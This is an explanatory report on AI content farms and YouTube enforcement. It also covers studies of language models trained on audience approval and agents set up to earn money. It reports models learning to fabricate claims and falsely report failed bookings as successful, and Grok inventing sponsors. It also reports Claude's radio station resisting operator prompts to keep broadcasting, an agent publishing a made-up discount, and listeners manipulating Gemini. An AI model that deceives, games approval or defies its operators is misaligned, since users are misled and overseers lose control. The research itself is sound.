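According to OutlierKit's *YouTube AI slop crackdown 2026* (2026), YouTube has also been testing a 30-day lock instead of immediate termination for some spam violations since October 2026, so that owners can clean up their channels. That would help people YouTube had penalised by mistake, but it would also give content farms a second chance.

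### A real face with an AI script

The Virelox presenters were real people, so there were no synthetic faces to detect. YouTube's automatic label responds to photorealistic AI images, and its persona rule applies to AI-generated characters. Neither covers a person who reads an AI script under a false name.

YouTube could try to detect AI-written scripts, but it allows creators to edit their scripts with AI. A rule against any AI-written sentence would catch many honest creators, and it would be hard to enforce because the text may be no different from dull human writing.

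The rule on repetition doesn't fit these channels especially well either. A reviewer watching one presenter might see a new story each day and conclude that the videos were varied enough. Riddance AI found signs of a single operation when it compared channels. Omar and Julian, for example, shared 304 script segments. A system that compares groups of accounts could find such overlap if the platform first suspected that the accounts were related.

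YouTube closed the network under its policies on "spam and deceptive practices", according to Semafor. TNW points out that these policies concern volume and authenticity, not accuracy. YouTube therefore doesn't have to decide whether each claim about Zohran Mamdani was true, which is an advantage when the accusations are political. But an operator with one presenter, one channel and original scripts could tell the same falsehoods without violating the policies.

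YouTube could discourage hired presenters through its penalties for creators whose behaviour causes serious harm to viewers, other creators or advertisers. These penalties can extend to channels on which the creator regularly appears. YouTube has not said whether it has used this power against hired presenters. Many of them may not know what they are part of, and the operator can hire a replacement for $26.

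### Honest creators who lose out

People made "faceless" videos, with narration over pictures or text, long before generative AI. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube's algorithm now favours on-camera hosts, which hurts faceless creators whose work is entirely human-made. If so, YouTube is using faces as a poor proxy for human authorship. It would favour a paid presenter reading a chatbot's script over a historian who writes and narrates her own documentaries without appearing in them.

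YouTube has also been asking viewers to rate videos for AI slop on a five-point scale. Creators doubt that viewers can judge this accurately, and some worry that Google will use the answers to train its own video models. Viewers can reasonably judge whether a video was worth watching, but many won't know who wrote it.

Rules on repetition have similar problems. A teacher may use the same format for every grammar lesson because students find it easier to follow. YouTube allows a recurring format if the substance changes, but someone has to judge whether it has changed enough. YouTube also refuses to pay channels that exclusively read out text from websites or news feeds, even if the authors have given permission. This rule would exclude a content farm that copies news reports, and perhaps a volunteer who reads articles aloud for blind people.

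Fstoppers notes that a system looking for coordinated slop could mistake media companies for content farms, because they often use shared templates, coordinated upload times and common software for several channels. Fewer than 1% of the Google system's terminations were overturned, but that figure leaves out wrongful terminations that were never appealed or were upheld on appeal. Restoring a channel also doesn't bring back the audience it lost while it was offline.

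When most channels are legitimate, a system with a low error rate can still wrongly penalize many of them. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 channels are content farms, and that a system flags 90% of the content farms and 2% of the legitimate channels. It would flag 45 content farms and 19 legitimate channels, so about three in ten flagged channels would be legitimate. Such a system could be useful to YouTube and still be unfair to a noticeable number of creators.

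YouTube has made at least one publicly known mistake. Kotzer (2026), in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*, cites a patient with the nerve disease ALS who has a Neuralink brain implant and can narrate only with an AI voice. YouTube cut off the channel's income, then apologised and restored it.

Political removals are harder to assess from outside. In April 2026 YouTube terminated a pro-Iran group's channel of Lego-themed videos mocking Donald Trump, again for spam and deceptive practices (MacDonald, 2026, *YouTube bans a pro-Iran channel producing anti-Trump videos*). Viewers were unlikely to mistake Lego figures for real footage, so the violation was presumably in how the group ran the account. Without more detail, the public can't tell whether YouTube was removing manipulation or unwelcome satire.

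### What the platforms stand to gain and lose

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said in January 2026 that reducing AI slop was a priority for the year but that YouTube would support good AI content, according to Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026). Halprin made the same distinction in July, saying that AI lets people make more good videos but also enables "content farming", which YouTube does not want in its payment scheme.

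YouTube has commercial reasons to mean this. Advertisers may pay less to appear beside junk. Halprin also said that viewers who dislike manipulative videos might not return to the channel "or maybe even the platform", according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). A content farm that drives viewers off the platform costs YouTube money even if its own videos get plenty of views.

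YouTube also has reasons not to restrict AI content too broadly. More than a million channels used its AI tools in December 2025, according to the Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026), and Kotzer notes that Google has invested in companies making AI-generated video for the site. A broad rule against AI content would penalise customers for using products that Google sells or promotes. YouTube can also keep running advertisements on some videos after it stops paying their creators, so demonetisation may cost it less than removal.

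Even so, YouTube may soon bar AI-made music from the pool of Premium subscription money, according to a Variety report that Kotzer relayed on 5 December 2026. Under the plan, the music could still earn advertising revenue if it met the usual originality rules. Record companies want such a rule, and they have much more bargaining power than viewers misled by a fake political channel because YouTube needs their music.

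X has mixed interests. Fake war footage may keep people on the site, but the company was also paying some of the people who posted it. Stopping those payments saves X money without reducing the number of posts it can run advertisements beside, so it is unsurprising that X began there and left unpaid accounts alone.

### How to tell whether there is less of it

Removal counts don't show whether the platforms' measures have worked, because they leave out how many content farms remain. Suppose a platform has 20,000 content farms in one month and removes 10,000. A month later it has 40,000 and removes 15,000. It can truthfully report that removals rose by half, even though the number of surviving farms rose from 10,000 to 25,000. The same problem applies to the 130,000 channels in the Google study. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO allegedly finds 420 YouTube channels spreading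 political misinformation in Europe* (2025) reports that YouTube had removed more than 2.1 million channels for breaking its community guidelines, but that figure has the same problem and also covers every kind of violation.

A better measure would come from a random sample of new uploads each month. People unaware of the upload date would judge whether each video was mass-produced, using the same definition throughout. The sample would have to include videos that YouTube later removed, or successful enforcement would look as if fewer mass-produced videos had been uploaded. A sample of 10,000 would be enough to estimate the overall share, even though YouTube receives more than 20 million videos a day. Political videos are a small part of the total and would need a larger sample of their own.

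Views matter as well as uploads. If the number of synthetic videos doubled but hardly anyone saw them, YouTube's recommendation system would be doing much of what its removals are supposed to do. In October 2025 Kapwing opened a new account and found that 104 of the first 500 Shorts, or 21%, were AI-generated. The test would be easy to repeat, but to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 21% to 18%, researchers would need about 2,700 Shorts each time. They would need more if they used only a few accounts, because the recommendations within an account influence one another. Results from a new account also can't show what a retired person who watches political news every day sees.

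Outside researchers can also use *TubeCensus* (2026), which tracks YouTube channels and their subscriber counts over time, though its coverage favours channels with more subscribers. It could help show whether large synthetic channels were disappearing, but it would miss many of the small channels that replaced them.

Only the platforms can link replacement channels to their owners. YouTube knows who receives the money, so it could count how often a person or company that had lost one channel was earning from another six months later. It could also publish how much it paid channels before closing them for spam, how much it withheld, and how long they had been earning. Falling payments to such channels would be good evidence that the business was shrinking, unless YouTube had become worse at finding them.

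Google already publishes some comparable information about state-linked and other influence operations. For example, *Influence operations bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Google terminated 110 YouTube channels linked to Chile that were campaigning in Colombia's presidential election. A similar bulletin on commercial political networks could give their country, subject, views and earnings without naming the owners. If YouTube started one before it raises its payment thresholds on 1 February 2027, researchers could compare the months before and after the change.

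## What happens when a language model is trained to win an audience?

People who run synthetic channels usually pick the successful videos themselves and ask a language model for more like them. A developer could instead train the model on the posts an audience preferred. Researchers have tried this, mostly with simulated audiences. The trained models generally got better at winning approval, but several also made more things up. The headline figures for the best-known result overstate its strength.

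### Two small models and an audience of film characters

El and Zou (2025) tested this at Stanford University and reported the results in *Moloch's Bargain*. The title comes from a 2014 essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander named races to the bottom after Moloch, a god to whom worshippers were said to sacrifice children. The linguistics blog Language Log traces the history in *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025).

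El and Zou used two downloadable models that are small by current standards, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models wrote social media posts about news articles, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and sales pitches for electronics. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. For the news posts, El and Zou instructed the models to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts".

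For each article, the model wrote two posts, with some reasoning before each. Twenty simulated readers then each chose the post they would "like". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all twenty, using descriptions from a dataset of film characters. El and Zou give Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* as one example. The readers didn't see the article, so they couldn't check the posts against it.

El and Zou kept the post that most readers preferred, discarded the other, and fine-tuned the model on the winners, meaning that they trained it further on those selected examples. This is called rejection fine-tuning. Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

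Loss(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m | a)]

Here *a* is the article, *m* is the winning post together with the reasoning before it, and π_θ(*m* | *a*) is the probability that a model with parameters θ produces *m* when given *a*. E is the average over the training articles. The loss falls as the winning posts become more probable. The formula does not include accuracy or the reason a post won.

El and Zou also tried a variant they call text feedback. Each simulated reader wrote some thoughts about the two posts before choosing one, and the model then learned to predict all twenty readers' thoughts as well as to produce the winning post. These thoughts may show which part of the winning post a reader liked, which a vote alone doesn't show.

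### What the percentages mean

The table gives the main results. A win rate is the share of contests that the trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement.

| Measure | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News posts: win rate | Qwen | 50% | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| | Llama | 50% | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| News posts: "disinformation" | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
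| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| News posts: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Campaign statements: win rate | Qwen | 50% | 52.4% | 53.0% |
| | Llama | 50% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Campaign statements: "disinformation" | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Campaign statements: populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
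| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Sales pitches: win rate | Qwen | 50% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| | Llama | 50% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Sales pitches: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |

The paper's abstract reports that on social media "a 7.5% engagement boost comes with 188.6% more disinformation". The boost is the 7.5 points by which Qwen's win rate of 57.5% exceeded an even split, not a 7.5% increase in likes. Every simulated reader had to pick one of the two posts, while a real user can scroll past both. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports more plainly that the trained model won 57.5% of the time and the original won 42.5%.

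The 188.6% increase in disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Disinformation remained uncommon despite this large relative increase. The abstract does not mention that the same training reduced Llama's disinformation from about 80 posts to 57 while also raising its win rate. The abstract's 16.3% rise in the promotion of harmful behaviour amounts to about three more posts.

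Its sentence on elections combines results from different models. The 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama trained with text feedback. The 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populism come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in vote share. Combining them doesn't consistently exaggerate the result, since Llama's disinformation rose 26.2% and its populism 8.5%.

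An editor who reads Language Log mocked the abstract's "spurious precision". El and Zou kept the same percentages in the listing for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

The most consistent political result was a rise in populism, which occurred for both models under both training methods, and again when El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience. One trained model wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution" where the original model had only praised a "defender of our Constitution". Whether this counts as a failure is partly a political judgement, since some candidates want to sound populist.

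### What counted as disinformation

Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, judged the output. For disinformation, it checked whether a post introduced numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the source. This test would miss a false story about a politician if the story contained no new numbers, and it would flag a correct number that came from outside the source.

One of El and Zou's own examples concerns a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The article said that at least 78 people had died, and the post trained with text feedback said 80. The post was unfaithful to its source, but 80 is compatible with "at least 78", and it is a long way from inventing a recount that never took place. The untrained model's post gave no death toll at all. If training leads a model to use more numbers, more of them will be wrong even if it is just as careful with each one. (Hackenburg and colleagues found something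 similar in conversations, where the more persuasive models packed in more claims and got more of them wrong.)

El and Zou checked the judge against human annotators on 20 examples for each question. On disinformation in news posts, the judge and the annotators agreed on 18. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o can spot a new number, but it doesn't improve the definition of disinformation.

The results with the second audience cast more doubt on the main finding. El and Zou replaced the film characters with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Qwen's disinformation rate then fell from 2.70% to 2.38% with rejection fine-tuning but rose to 4.79% with text feedback. Llama's rate fell with both methods.

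The untrained models' rates also differed between the two sets of results, although their instructions never mentioned an audience. Qwen's rate was 1.66% in one set and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. Differences of one or two points can evidently appear without any training. The paper's margins of error don't include this variation because they come from running the judge three times. Qwen's rise under text feedback is larger than these differences, so it is probably real, but the smaller changes in the table could easily be chance.

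The only test on real people covered sales pitches. Thirty-eight participants compared Llama's pitches from before and after training with text feedback, and chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Simulated customers had chosen the trained model's pitches 55.9% of the time, so the simulation predicted this preference very well. But liking a pitch for a watch case is weak evidence of whether real readers reward false political news. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented claims, because they can draw on outside knowledge.

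El and Zou also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, a stronger model than the other two. On news posts its win rate was 51.7% with rejection fine-tuning and 49.0% with text feedback, so there was little or no improvement. They report only win rates for this model, so the test doesn't show whether it became less accurate.

### How approval can teach falsehood

Nobody instructed these models to deceive. Selection can be enough, provided that invented details sometimes appear by accident and readers like them. Let *p* be the share of posts that contain an invented figure, and *w* the chance that readers prefer such a post to one without. If the training pairs posts at random and the model copies the mix of winners exactly, then:

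Share after one round = p² + 2 × w × p × (1 − p)

When *w* is 50%, the share does not change. Suppose instead that 2% of posts contain an invented figure and that readers prefer those posts 70% of the time. After one round the share is 2.8%. If the advantage persists, it reaches about 10% after five rounds and 41% after ten. The share grows because readers like precise figures and cannot check them, even if the model has no aim of misleading anyone.

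The formula also reveals a gap in El and Zou's evidence. One round of choosing between two posts can at most double the share, but Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 3.97% after one round of rejection fine-tuning. Chance may account for the excess, or fine-tuning may have made the model less careful regardless of what readers preferred. In the sales task, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by more than half while its win rate barely moved, which also suggests that something besides success with the audience was involved. A third copy of the model, fine-tuned on posts picked at random, would be a useful control. If it invented as many figures as the copy trained on winners, the audience's taste would not be the cause.

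*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) gives a clearer case of approval rewarding falsehood. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking software returns an error that the user cannot see. Users who learn about the error tend to give a thumbs-down, while those who believe the booking went through give a thumbs-up. Over repeated rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

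The same problem arises whenever the person giving approval knows less than the model. The simulated readers in the Stanford experiment couldn't see the news article, and a viewer of a synthetic channel usually hasn't read the script's sources. Approval then measures whether a claim sounds right. (Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher, who neglects whatever the test leaves out, is the human equivalent.)

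Williams and colleagues also had users ask about politics, and during training the chatbot came to agree strongly with their views, however extreme. In another setting, it gave advice to people tempted by drugs, violence or theft. When only 2% of users were gullible and rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and behave properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language detected almost nothing, so a model trained on a mass audience could look safe on average and still mislead the most gullible people in it.

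The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training can do if such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are. They found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead real human evaluators, though with less at stake.

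### Learning the mood of a network

A post on a real platform has to spread from one person to another. Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, added this to the training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to do whatever earned a high one. The model was the small Gemma-2B, and its readers followed a fixed rule:

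A reader engages if |sentiment of the post − reader's opinion| ≤ 0.2

Reward = √(readability score × number of engaged readers)

Opinion and sentiment both run from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). When a reader engages with a post, that reader's followers see it too, and this repeats until nobody new engages.

Suppose 60 readers have an opinion of 0.1 and 40 have an opinion of 0.9. A balanced post at 0.5 engages nobody, because it is 0.4 away from both groups. A post at 0.1 can engage 60 people and a post at 0.9 can engage 40. The model therefore gets the most reward by matching the opinion of the larger group, or of whichever group it can reach from its place in the network. Whether the post is true does not affect the reward. The readability score does not favour plain writing, because it uses a measure that rises as the text gets harder to read.

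Gemma learned to take its audience's side, like the bearded presenter who attacked Trump and later Democrats. In networks with negative opinions, its posts turned from positive to negative without any instruction about tone. The researchers also used the follower networks of 7,589 Twitter users who discussed Brexit and 2,894 who discussed Italy's 2016 constitutional referendum. The model adapted to each side in separate Leave and Remain communities, though it took longer with Remain because training had to overcome its tendency to write positive posts.

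The engagement rule directly implies that negative posts win in a negative network, so this result is not evidence about how people behave. The rule has some support, since the tweets that spread furthest in the Brexit data also tended to score higher in the simulation. But sentiment is a crude substitute for opinion. One real pro-Leave tweet in the data called British democracy broken, a negative statement in support of the side the model treats as positive.

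A result from a single audience simulated by language models, such as the twenty film characters, may depend on setup choices that have nothing to do with real readers. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tested whether a curated feed produces more activity among simulated users than a chronological one. It could, but the effect depended on how many actions each user could take, whether the instructions asked for realistic behaviour, and which of two sizes of Qwen model played the users.

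### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of *Moloch's Bargain*, though it rewards persuasion instead of likes. It turns 1,221 historical trials at London's Old Bailey into a game between two language models. One plays a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, and the other plays a sceptical juror who starts with a 10% belief that the defendant is guilty. After three rounds of argument, the prosecutor's reward is the rise in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

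Falsehood is much easier to measure in this setting because the researchers can compare every claim with the list of evidence. The automated judge looked for invented numbers, people, objects and documents. Human annotators agreed with its decisions about dishonest and coercive tactics 95% of the time in a sample of 30 games.

Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised the juror's belief to about 47% on average. After 100 training steps, that average rose to about 96%, and invented claims increased from about one per game to more than six. The 4-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions showed a similar pattern. Despite instructions to be honest, the trained prosecutor in a case about a sailor's stolen bag cited "a public-house surveillance video", although the court records end in 1913.

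The increase is far larger and clearer than El and Zou's, but the juror was unusually easy to deceive. It had been told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but would never present false evidence. A juror told to expect lies might have rejected the surveillance video. The result is most relevant to viewers who trust a channel and don't check its claims.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise false claims they had made up. They collected false claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was true. Models from later in training accepted more of the false claims, even though the ones they produced themselves were easier to spot. They made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. Some of their false claims are therefore closer to confusion than to lying. An operator who asked such a model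 to check its own script would get a less reliable answer after training than before.

The tactics associated with larger changes in the juror's belief included logical argument as well as fabrication and misrepresentation. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, so the training could reinforce either.

### Attempts to prevent it

Instructions have little effect once training rewards something else. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor definitions of 11 forbidden tactics, including false information and threats. Before any training, this reduced the number of forbidden tactics per game by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. The models returned to these tactics as training progressed, sometimes after identifying them as forbidden in their written reasoning. Training on honest examples beforehand helped more, but much of that benefit also faded.

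A penalty in the reward lasted longer:

Reward = rise in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics used

The formula leaves out the small bonus for format. A forbidden tactic that raises belief by 0.2 now lowers the total reward, but one that raises belief by 0.4 still increases it. The penalty applies once per type of tactic, so six invented claims are penalized no more than one. This may help explain why the penalty reduced threats and other coercion more than it reduced falsehood.

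With the penalty, the use of forbidden tactics fell by 55% to 57%. When training started from honest examples written by GPT-5.4 mini, the reduction was 72% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one. But the models were less persuasive than those trained without a penalty, so an operator interested only in results would have a reason to leave the penalty out. The same judge model imposed the penalty and counted the remaining tactics, so some of the improvement could come from the trained models learning what that judge misses.

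After training, the models could recognise fabrications almost perfectly, but they still used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data can replace one bad behaviour with another. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the filter in the booking task, the chatbot stopped claiming false successes but began to discourage people from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter missed these replies because they looked like advice. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

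Companies that control access to their models can refuse to train them for some purposes. OpenAI's system rejected El and Zou's attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o mini on campaign statements, but accepted the sales and social media tasks. An operator can avoid such checks by downloading an open model, as El and Zou did for their main experiment.

### When the reward is real clicks or money

Companies have been using language models to attract real audiences since at least 2023. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) describes using them to generate email notifications and other content that users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor would be more likely to click.

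Meta has tested this on a much larger scale, in advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that rewrites advertisers' text. The researchers used Meta's records of advertisements that were identical except for their wording to train a second model to predict which wording would get more clicks. They then trained AdLlama to write text that the second model scored highly.

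For ten weeks in 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. About 3.3% of views led to a click with AdLlama, compared with about 3.1% with the other model, a relative increase of 6.7%. Training on audience behaviour can therefore get more clicks from real people, although the gain was modest, at about two extra clicks per thousand views. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, did not measure whether the advertisements became less accurate.

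Real audiences give a much noisier signal than simulated ones. Someone comparing two headlines would have to show each about 120,000 times to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%. Purchases are rarer than clicks, so Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks. Meta could also hold the picture and the target audience constant, whereas two political videos usually differ in subject, thumbnail and time of upload, so it is hard to tell which feature attracted the views.

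AdLlama learned from a single batch of old data. Repetition matters because a small advantage compounds when each round builds on the last, as the formula for invented figures shows. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) uses clicks on advertisements as they run, aiming for text with a higher click rate than the version a person wrote.

Advertisers also choose which of AdLlama's suggestions to publish and can edit them. A shop may be held responsible if it advertises a watch case as silicone when the case is made of something else. A content farm that uploads scripts without reading them lacks this check.

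If the reward were income instead of clicks, the model would also learn which viewers bring in the most money. At $5 per 1,000 views, 10,000 views from a rich country earn $50, while 25,000 views from a mixed audience at $1 per 1,000 earn $25. Training on clicks would favor the mixed audience even though it earns half as much. Losing payment for breaking the rules would act as a penalty, but it often comes months later and applies to the whole channel, so the model would get little information about which video caused it.

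Training is cheap enough for a small operator to try. Each of El and Zou's training runs took one or two hours on a single high-end graphics processor. If renting one costs $3 an hour, a run costs $3 to $6, less than the fee for one video with a hired presenter. This estimate leaves out the simulated readers and the technical skill required. None of the investigations into political channels reported a specially trained model. The operators may not need one, because copying last week's most popular video into the next set of instructions favors the same qualities as training.

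## What do AI agents do when told to earn money from an audience?

A developer can also run an unmodified language model as an AI agent, with tools, some money and an instruction to earn more from an audience. Several groups have tried this in public since 2025, with radio stations, online shops and video channels. The agents produced a lot of material but usually earned little. One radio station became intensely political for a time, though probably not because it was told to make a profit.

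### Who chooses the next topic?

Radio has examples of three levels of automation. At Radio Tel Aviv in Israel, Google's Gemini drafts scripts for a synthetic presenter called Odelia AI, and a person reviews and edits them before broadcast. At HIPTHER.FM, a station for the gaming and technology industries, software turns headlines from news feeds into scripts and broadcasts a bulletin every hour from 7 am to 7 pm. On Andon FM, an experiment by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, agents decide what to play, what to talk about and how to spend the money. Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote about all three with help from ChatGPT, argues that autonomy depends on who makes the next decision and has little to do with the voice.

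On a political channel, a pipeline keeps making videos about Alberta separatism until somebody changes the settings, while an agent that could see its revenue might drop the subject by itself and try petrol prices the next day. Outsiders usually can't tell which of the two runs a channel, as with the TikTok accounts that AI Forensics called "agentic".

| What runs the channel | What a person still decides | Political example | Evidence of income from politics |
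|---|---|---|---|
| A person using AI tools | The subject of each post | The woman in West Java who posted about Pauline Hanson | The Guardian reported that Meta was paying accounts like hers |
| An automated pipeline | The general subject and the template | Probably some of the Ukraine-war channels | DFRLab saw advertisements but could not confirm payment |
| An agent that picks topics from revenue data | The goal | None known | None |

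Virelox doesn't fit neatly into any one row, because by its founder's account it combined automated channel creation with a large human staff.

The evidence of income is strongest for operations in which a person does the most work. This may be partly because these people are easier to find and sometimes talk to reporters, while owners of successful pipelines have good reason to keep quiet. The weaker evidence for pipelines therefore doesn't show that they earn nothing from politics. The evidence on agents that choose their own topics comes from experiments, none of which was designed to produce political content.

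### Four radio stations with $20 each

Andon Labs gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each a radio station, $20 in starting money and the same instructions. The main instruction was "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit." Andon also told the agents, in effect, to assume the broadcast would never end. Each agent could buy songs, plan the schedule, search the web for news, post on X, read its audience statistics and look for sponsors.

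After about six months, the four stations had earned only a few hundred dollars between them, according to Barrett Media's *Andon Labs Experiment AI Agents Aren't Ready for Radio* (2026). Gemini made the only sponsorship deal, in which a startup paid $45 for a month of advertisements. Grok made up deals with "xAI sponsors" and "crypto sponsors" that did not exist, as The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports. (xAI is the company that developed Grok.)

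The quality of the programmes probably didn't help earnings. Gemini began with a warm, natural style, but after four days it was matching disasters with ironic songs. It followed an item on the Bhola cyclone, which killed 500,000 people, with Pitbull's "Timber", on the grounds that both involved things falling down. Later its use of the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" rose from 80 to 229 times a day. Grok repeated the same weather message every three minutes for 84 days. Andon blamed the poor business results partly on the simple software that connected the models to their tools, and has since replaced it.

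The stations' income rose sharply once people were listening. Shimabukuro gives figures from Andon's 7 July update, which cover the period since the public launch on 14 May 2026. The last column is revenue divided by listening time.

| Station | Model | Listening hours | Revenue | Revenue per listening hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies | Claude | 11,200 | $2,662 | 24 cents |
| Backlink Broadcast | Gemini | 9,700 | $1,948 | 20 cents |
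| OpenAIR | GPT | 4,300 | $586 | 14 cents |
| Grok and Roll Radio | Grok | 2,400 | $505 | 21 cents |

The total is about $5,700 in under eight weeks, compared with a few hundred dollars in the previous six months. For most of that earlier period, the stations had almost no audience. Thousands of people then arrived because of the publicity, and Andon had also changed the software and some of the models, so the increase isn't good evidence that the agents had become better at business.

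The rate of income also suggests that people were paying for the novelty. Claude's listeners stayed for 18.5 minutes on average, so 11,200 hours is about 36,000 sessions, and $2,662 is roughly $73 per thousand sessions. A radio session is longer than most YouTube views, but this is still 28 times the median RPM that AIR Media-Tech found for news channels. Ordinary advertising probably doesn't account for much of the income. One person paid Grok a dollar, and Grok treated them as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times.

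None of these figures is a profit. Running a language model and a synthetic voice around the clock costs money, and Andon found that the agents quickly spent their earnings on more songs. They could write software, buy advertisements and email potential clients, but they mostly bought music, talked and responded to listeners.

### How Claude's station became political

The station first ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It named the victim of a shooting in Minneapolis by ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, condemned the White House and spent the rest of its budget on protest songs. It also discussed trade unions, strikes and work-life balance, and began to question its own working conditions. In a long broadcast on 4 March 2026, it described the system as "designed to keep me performing" and directed listeners to real immigration justice organisations.

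Claude also tried to stop broadcasting. Andon sent automated messages of encouragement to keep the station on air, but Claude treated them as orders from an authority and became more defiant. In April Andon moved the station to another model, Claude Opus 4.7, which seems to have been steadier.

Little of this looks like an attempt to make money. A station that goes off the air earns nothing, and Claude was sending its listeners to other organisations instead of asking them to support the station. It also had almost no listeners, so it could hardly have learned from its audience that politics was popular, as the site owners in Veles did.

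GPT had the same goal but mostly avoided politics. Its station mentioned real political figures or bodies 1.3 times a day on average, and never more than 11 times. The other three stations each passed 100 mentions on several days, although these counts don't show whether a station was campaigning or reporting the news.

A likelier explanation is that agents left running for months tend to get stuck on something. Gemini got stuck on its catchphrase, Grok on its weather message, and Claude on the news from Minneapolis. Andon called Claude's fixation "probably arbitrary" and thought a different week's news would have led it to a different cause. The instruction to develop a personality may also have contributed, since strong opinions are an easy way to sound distinctive.

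Andon told all four stations to make money, so the experiment can't rule out that instruction as a cause of stations becoming political. Each station also ran a different model. To test the instruction's effect, Andon would need to run many copies of one model, half with the instruction and half without. If 20% of stations became political without it and 50% did with it, Andon would need about 39 stations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference.

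Claude's station had 41% of all listening time between May and July, but this doesn't show that political content attracted listeners, because the 4 March broadcast was earlier and the station was by then running on a different model. Andon noticed that Claude often acknowledged individual listeners and had a warmer style, while GPT engaged with them less and came third.

The public launch brought a different political problem, as some new listeners tried to manipulate the presenters. In one episode they got Gemini to broadcast a Nazi marching song, for which it later apologised. The extremism in that case came from the audience. An agent that earns money by pleasing callers has a reason to do what they ask, so it needs some way to recognise the callers it should refuse. The sponsor that paid Grok a dollar raises a similar worry, since a political client would gladly pay less than a cent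 each for 131 mentions.

### A contest to sell T-shirts

A contest in the AI Village gives a clearer case of an agent making false claims while trying to earn money. In the Village, a project of AI Digest, language models use computers and a group chat to pursue goals in public. On 26 June 2025 the organisers told four agents to open online shops and compete to make the most profit. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) gives the results, which an organiser took from the shops' accounts on 16 July.

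| Agent | Developer | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 4 | $106 | $22 |

In AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, the agents had no money for advertising, so they wrote articles instead. Opus found that Telegraph, a publishing site, let it post instantly without verifying an email address, and it published more than 25 articles there. One purported to explain why 47% of orders came between 5:42 and 7:51 in the evening. Another announced nine orders in an hour and a "mystery discount" that might end at any second.

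Opus said that customers were getting an unexplained 38.5% discount. o3 went through the checkout, found no such discount, and published an article saying so. Opus then presented that article as part of the mystery. o3 had a reason to check the claim because it was competing with Opus, whereas viewers of a synthetic news channel seldom check its claims.

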